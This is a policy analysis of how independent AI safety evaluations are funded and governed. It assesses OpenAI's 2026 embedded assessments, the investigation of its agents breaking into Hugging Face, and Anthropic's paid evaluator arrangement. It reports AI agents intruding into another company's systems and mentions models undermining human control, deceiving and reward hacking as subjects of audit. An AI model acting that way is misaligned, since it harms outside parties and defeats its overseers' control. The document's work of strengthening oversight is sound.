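### Public funding

Taxpayers can pay for evaluations through a government institute that tests models itself or hires outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute works this way. Brundage and colleagues say that it has £66 million a year in funding and over 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources. An institute with its own budget doesn't need a developer's fee and can study risks that no company would pay to investigate.

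Politicians can stop a government institute's funding. They may want a domestic company to succeed, or they may lose interest in safety after an election. CAISI's shift towards national security in 2025 shows how quickly an institute's priorities can change. Scholl doubts that testing can be separated from politics at all, and points out that good evidence of vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of political disputes. A budget that runs for several years and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss can give an institute some protection, but it would still struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay.

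It also seems unfair to charge taxpayers for checking a profitable company's product. Kalkar and colleagues draw on Steven Shavell's economic argument that people engaged in a risky activity usually know its risks best, yet may do too little about them. Charging the company for verification puts the cost on the party that creates the risk and profits from it.

A government can charge the company for a review and still make the decision itself. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe. Unlike a company that chooses its own auditor, a drug company can't switch to a more lenient regulator in the same country. Government and industry can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which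 studies air pollution, while separate committees evaluate its research projects independently of the sponsors.

### Insurers who would bear the loss

LawAI wants a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that would pay for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. It could send its own auditor before setting the premium, and the developer would cover the cost through that premium. The insurer would lose money if its auditor were too lenient, whereas a rating agency lost none of its own capital when a bond it had rated too highly failed.

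Combining inspection with insurance predates AI. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the inspection organisations known as TÜV to this association. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD worked for the dam's owner, so it lacked an insurer's financial reason to be cautious.

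Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural employers of auditors, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. Insurers could learn what made boilers dangerous because boilers exploded often, and one explosion did not set off others. AI disasters, however, might be rare, or many might happen at once. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie warn that widespread risks are hard to insure, and that insurance will encourage good assessments only if the law makes clear who is liable. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies.

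The limit on a policy creates a further problem. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a thorough audit would lead the developer to halve that chance. The audit prevents an expected loss of:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer saves far less:

0.0005 × $1 billion = $0.5 million a year

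The insurer would not willingly spend more than $500,000 a year on an audit worth $50 million to the public. A law could require more cover, but only up to what insurers could pay. Developers would also choose their insurers, and an insurer that expected no claims for many years might win business by asking few questions. It would be risking its own money, but perhaps its risk would be smaller than the risk to everyone else.

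Insurance is therefore a useful addition to an independent audit but a poor replacement for one. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer with a good report from the common fund's auditor. That would give the developer a financial reason to fix problems without letting it choose its auditor.

### Matching the option to the job

A small evaluator that wants to test new models can't wait for a levy. Donations suit it best, preferably from several sources, and its agreement with the developer should include AEF-1's conditions. If it has to accept fees, it should also disclose what share of its income comes from them.

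Annual audits required by law are predictable, so a fund has time to invite bids and assign an auditor. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, perhaps before such a fund exists. If so, the best temporary arrangement is for the developer to pay, with the full set of safeguards in place. Of those safeguards, an overseer is the most worth creating early.

An incident investigation can't wait for an ordinary round of bidding. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers a useful precedent. It can require an expert review of a financial firm and make the firm pay, and either the Authority or the firm may appoint the reviewer. After a serious AI incident, the regulator should appoint the investigator from a list of experts it has already vetted. The auditor that approved the model should give evidence but not lead the investigation, since its own work may have contributed to the incident.

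| Job | Best option | Cost in independence | Cost in speed | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluator testing new models | Donations from several sources, on AEF-1 terms | Still relies on developers for access and often for computing power; donors may favour certain risks | Quick once it has money and access, but fundraising can take months | Deep in a few subjects; hard to match developers' salaries |
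| Statutory annual audit | Compulsory levy, with a fund that assigns the auditor | Developers may lobby the fund or the officials who oversee it | Weeks or months for bids and objections, which the fund can schedule in advance | A new auditor has to learn the company's systems; few firms are qualified |
| Incident investigation | Regulator appoints the investigator and the developer pays the bill | The regulator may want to protect its own earlier decisions | Fast only with a vetted list and money in reserve | Some of the best experts may have to stand aside because they worked on the model |

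## Judging a real arrangement: OpenAI's outside assessments of 2026

The outside assessments that OpenAI arranged in 2026 don't exactly match any of these options. METR took no money for its work on the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is taking no fee for a later project. But in both cases OpenAI decided what the assessors could examine and for how long, so anyone who looked only at payments would overestimate the assessors' independence.

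### Seven questions to ask

| Question | The most worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Who pays, in money or in kind? | The developer, and the auditor can't afford to lose it as a client |
| Who picks the auditor's staff? | The developer can reject anyone without giving a reason |
| Who controls access? | The developer can narrow it at any time, and the auditor can't tell the public |
| Where are the working papers? | Only on the developer's computers |
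| Who can redact the report? | The developer, on any grounds and without leaving a trace |
| Who sees the full report? | Only the managers whose work it covers |
| Who settles disputes? | Those same managers |

A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. For example, redaction by the developer does less harm if a regulator can read the full text. If the parties won't say where the working papers are, it is safest to assume they are on the developer's computers.

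### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor as outside investigators, according to CNBC (2026). METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

The three investigators had very little time. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 working days between them. They apparently couldn't count on being invited back, so they would have had to start with whatever looked most urgent.

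Three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones concluded that the study was incomplete.

The investigators deserve credit for publishing these limits, which help readers decide how much to trust each finding. A finding is fairly reliable if a person confirmed the event in the logs, but a finding that there was no sign of something is weaker evidence, because an AI agent may have missed it.

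Because the investigators used AI agents, the working papers would also need to include the instructions they gave the agents, the logs each agent read and the summaries it produced. Without these, a later reviewer couldn't tell which parts of the evidence no human had looked at. Neither CNBC nor Mother Jones reports who kept this material. The other states' demand that OpenAI preserve its records may not protect notes held by METR or Redwood.

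On the seven questions, the investigation did well on pay and poorly on access. It also covered only one incident, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI generally followed its own safety rules.

### The September promises

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

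That would be a large change from a normal outside test. An employee who notices odd behaviour in a model can search the code, read old messages about it and ask the person who ran the training. An outside evaluator usually has to know what to request, and then wait for permission. Employee-like access would let evaluators follow leads that nobody foresaw when writing the contract.

The White House accord, which the companies signed later that month, is much less demanding. It is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that the companies and the government had not yet settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them and who they should report to.

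OpenAI therefore made two promises of very different strength. When it announced its first embedded assessments in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accepts that the assessments plausibly meet the accord's terms. But he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from that pledge.

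### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

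OpenAI disputed their account. It said that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts could both be true, because an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by giving an evaluator something the evaluator needed. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would have to know what the three shared and what the rules allowed, and the public statements CNBC quoted don't include either.

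The dismissals could affect later assessments whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. His account is secondhand, and he has a dispute with the company. Still, an employee might now hesitate to volunteer a concern to an assessor. A written promise that staff may answer assessors' questions without risking their jobs would help, especially if it defined what they must not reveal.

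Balesni also said that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and he said nobody had a good answer.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

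Apollo set out many of its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI described the scope of METR's and Goodfire's work in its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The table also draws on press reports.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
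| Time and staff | Four months, six people | No term reported | No term reported | Six weeks from early December |
| Who pays | No term reported | No term reported | No term reported | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and supplies devices and workspace |
| Who picks the assessor's staff | No term reported | No term reported | No term reported | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Who controls access | OpenAI, within agreed claims, models and periods | "Deep access", not defined | METR sets priorities within one training run and agreed limits | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
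| Where the working papers are | No term reported | No term reported | No term reported | No term in its announcement |
| Who can redact | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Who sees the full findings | No term reported | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | No term reported | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
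| Who settles disputes | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board committee |

METR assessed reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. "Alignment" refers to whether a model does what its developers intend.

#### Transluce: no fee, but OpenAI approves the staff

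Transluce will look at the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. It will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough.

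OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a developer could probably use one of them to keep out a harsh critic, so it would help if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected.

Its reporting on access is better. If Transluce asks for more access and OpenAI refuses, Transluce will publish what it requested and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This makes each refusal a little embarrassing for OpenAI. The published requests may still understate how limited the access was, because a tactful assessor might request only what it expects to get.

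Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is broad, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public until someone publishes it. Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models. This restriction matters more, because the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can cause harm before its release. ITPro reports in a headline that OpenAI will not release its next Astra model because of safety worries. If Transluce tested a model like that, it could not publish the results, even though OpenAI had kept the model internal because of the danger. Transluce's announcement doesn't make clear whether it could publish the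 results if OpenAI later released the model.

The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal-only models. Transluce can take disputes to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This is a real protection, because the committee is separate from the managers whose tests Transluce is judging. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and the announcement mentions no outside arbitrator who could overrule it.

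#### Apollo: what an employee says in conversation

Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, security or intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the conclusion. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its findings and the reader's ability to check them.

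OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee reveals on the employee's word alone. OpenAI must first confirm it in a formal statement (an "attestation"), or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI's monitoring failed on one group of computers for two weeks. Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitoring logs, but if those two weeks fall outside the period it may examine, it will depend on the attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but it can't tell them about the failure.

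The rule has a sensible purpose, since people misremember things and an auditor shouldn't publish a serious claim based on one remark. A financial auditor would also look for supporting evidence. But the company under examination decides whether to supply the attestation, and its choice of contacts affects which remarks Apollo hears.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo carry out the assessment, but it could also make Apollo slower to doubt the training, since it helped improve the company's earlier methods.

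#### METR and Goodfire: one training run, and help for OpenAI's researchers

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of the ways a developer's AI agents might misbehave. It said independent investigators would ideally have about the same access to code and systems as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

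OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR may sample versions of the model saved during one very large training run, and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run. Within the run, METR chooses what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

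Redaction may work differently for METR too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This rule is stricter than a right to request redactions, because nothing non-public appears unless the company agrees.

Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. Its researchers will examine models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its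 independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives the two companies an unusual financial connection.

Goodfire's work will have been worthwhile if it makes training safer. But OpenAI shouldn't count it as outside assurance, because an auditor that helps fix a model would later have to judge its own repairs.

#### The missing term on working papers

The publicly reported terms for the four assessments don't specify who keeps the working papers or for how long. OpenAI's announcement groups its protocols under six headings: scope, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, and publication. None of the headings is about record-keeping or pay.

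The on-site rules make the gap more important. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so their notes will presumably start out on OpenAI's equipment. If the contract lets them take a copy away or requires OpenAI to preserve one, that would address much of the concern. Otherwise, the assessors could end up like the auditors in the invented Illinois case, with a signed report and no evidence to support it.

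The board committee's copy helps only a little here. It will contain Transluce's complete findings, but it may not include the transcripts, discarded analyses and notes that someone else would need to check those findings.

### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Several critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

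Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's power to approve assessors' staff in many cases, choose whom they speak to and give each organisation different terms. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The article's main points about access match the assessors' announcements.

Slack shows why the missing access matters. If a monitoring tool raised an alarm and a manager dismissed it, the tool's log would show the alarm, but the reason for dismissing it might appear only in a message between two colleagues. Without those messages, an assessor can judge whether a safeguard worked but may struggle to learn how the company responded when it failed.

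Mowshowitz objects more broadly that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. Illinois will require auditors to check this from 2028. A developer could pass all four assessments even if it had released a model in breach of its own framework.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that it was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

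OpenAI's record gives that defence some support. Since GPT-4, it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. The new assessors have deeper access and more time than those testers had. If Apollo's six staff work full-time for about 85 working days, they will spend about 510 person-days on the project, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigators.

OpenAI also has practical reasons to withhold Slack messages. They may contain customers' data, personnel matters and legal advice, and some assessors work with OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI could deal with most of this by opening selected channels, or by having a trusted person search messages at an assessor's request. Security is therefore a better reason to limit access than to refuse it.

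Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as credible work that OpenAI had voluntarily commissioned from good partners. He quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who called the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. That seems fair, since the agreements clearly improve on four days with a finished model but fall well short of what Altman promised.

The narrow scope may already be limiting what Apollo can conclude. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from researchers at Nightingale that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. It is unclear whether OpenAI tightened the terms after November or the article describes the limits Apollo announced at the start. If the terms haven't changed, the article adds a prediction about the outcome but doesn't report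 a new restriction.

### Dependence without a fee

METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, so it hardly needed OpenAI's money. But it accepted a narrower project than it had proposed, because only OpenAI could give it access to the company's training runs. Refusing would have left METR with nothing to study, and OpenAI could still have announced its three other assessors.

Transluce also has future access at stake. Its pilot should end around mid-January 2027, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment would give Transluce access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. The details are not settled, so Transluce may be finishing a critical report while negotiating for the access it most wants.

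An assessor might leave out one harsh paragraph rather than risk losing a much better project, and might be right that the public would learn more from the second project. METR is in a similar position while the scope of its monitoring assessment remains open. Apollo has also called its pilot a first step towards broader access.

So far, the assessors don't appear timid. Transluce published its remark about employee-like access on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement. The Hugging Face investigators were frank about the limits of their work, and Apollo insisted on the right to describe its conditions. But criticising the terms of an assessment is easier than reporting a danger that could delay a valuable product, and none of the four has yet had to report such a danger under these agreements.

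The parties could reduce the pressure by agreeing on the second assessment before the first one begins. OpenAI could then cancel it only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a security breach, and would have to give those reasons to the board committee in writing. The assessor would also need to be free to disclose the cancellation publicly. These terms would not restrict OpenAI much if it already intends to continue.

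### Anthropic's different bargain

Anthropic has chosen almost the opposite combination of payment and access. It pays Accenture directly to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. These staff are to have much the same access as employees, and will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

Anthropic said publicly that it was paying because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR and other non-profits about trying parts of embedded evaluation using the non-profits' own funding.

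Broad access makes Faculty's staff more likely to find a problem nobody expected. But Accenture has a fee and a wider business relationship to protect. Transluce has less to lose financially but may never see the relevant evidence. An evaluator with its own funding and access as broad as Faculty's would avoid both weaknesses, and Anthropic's talks with the non-profits could produce something close to that.

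Employee-like access would still need rules for what happens afterwards. CNBC's account of Anthropic's plans covers who pays and what the evaluators will do, but not who approves their staff, keeps their working papers, redacts their report, reads the full version or settles disputes.
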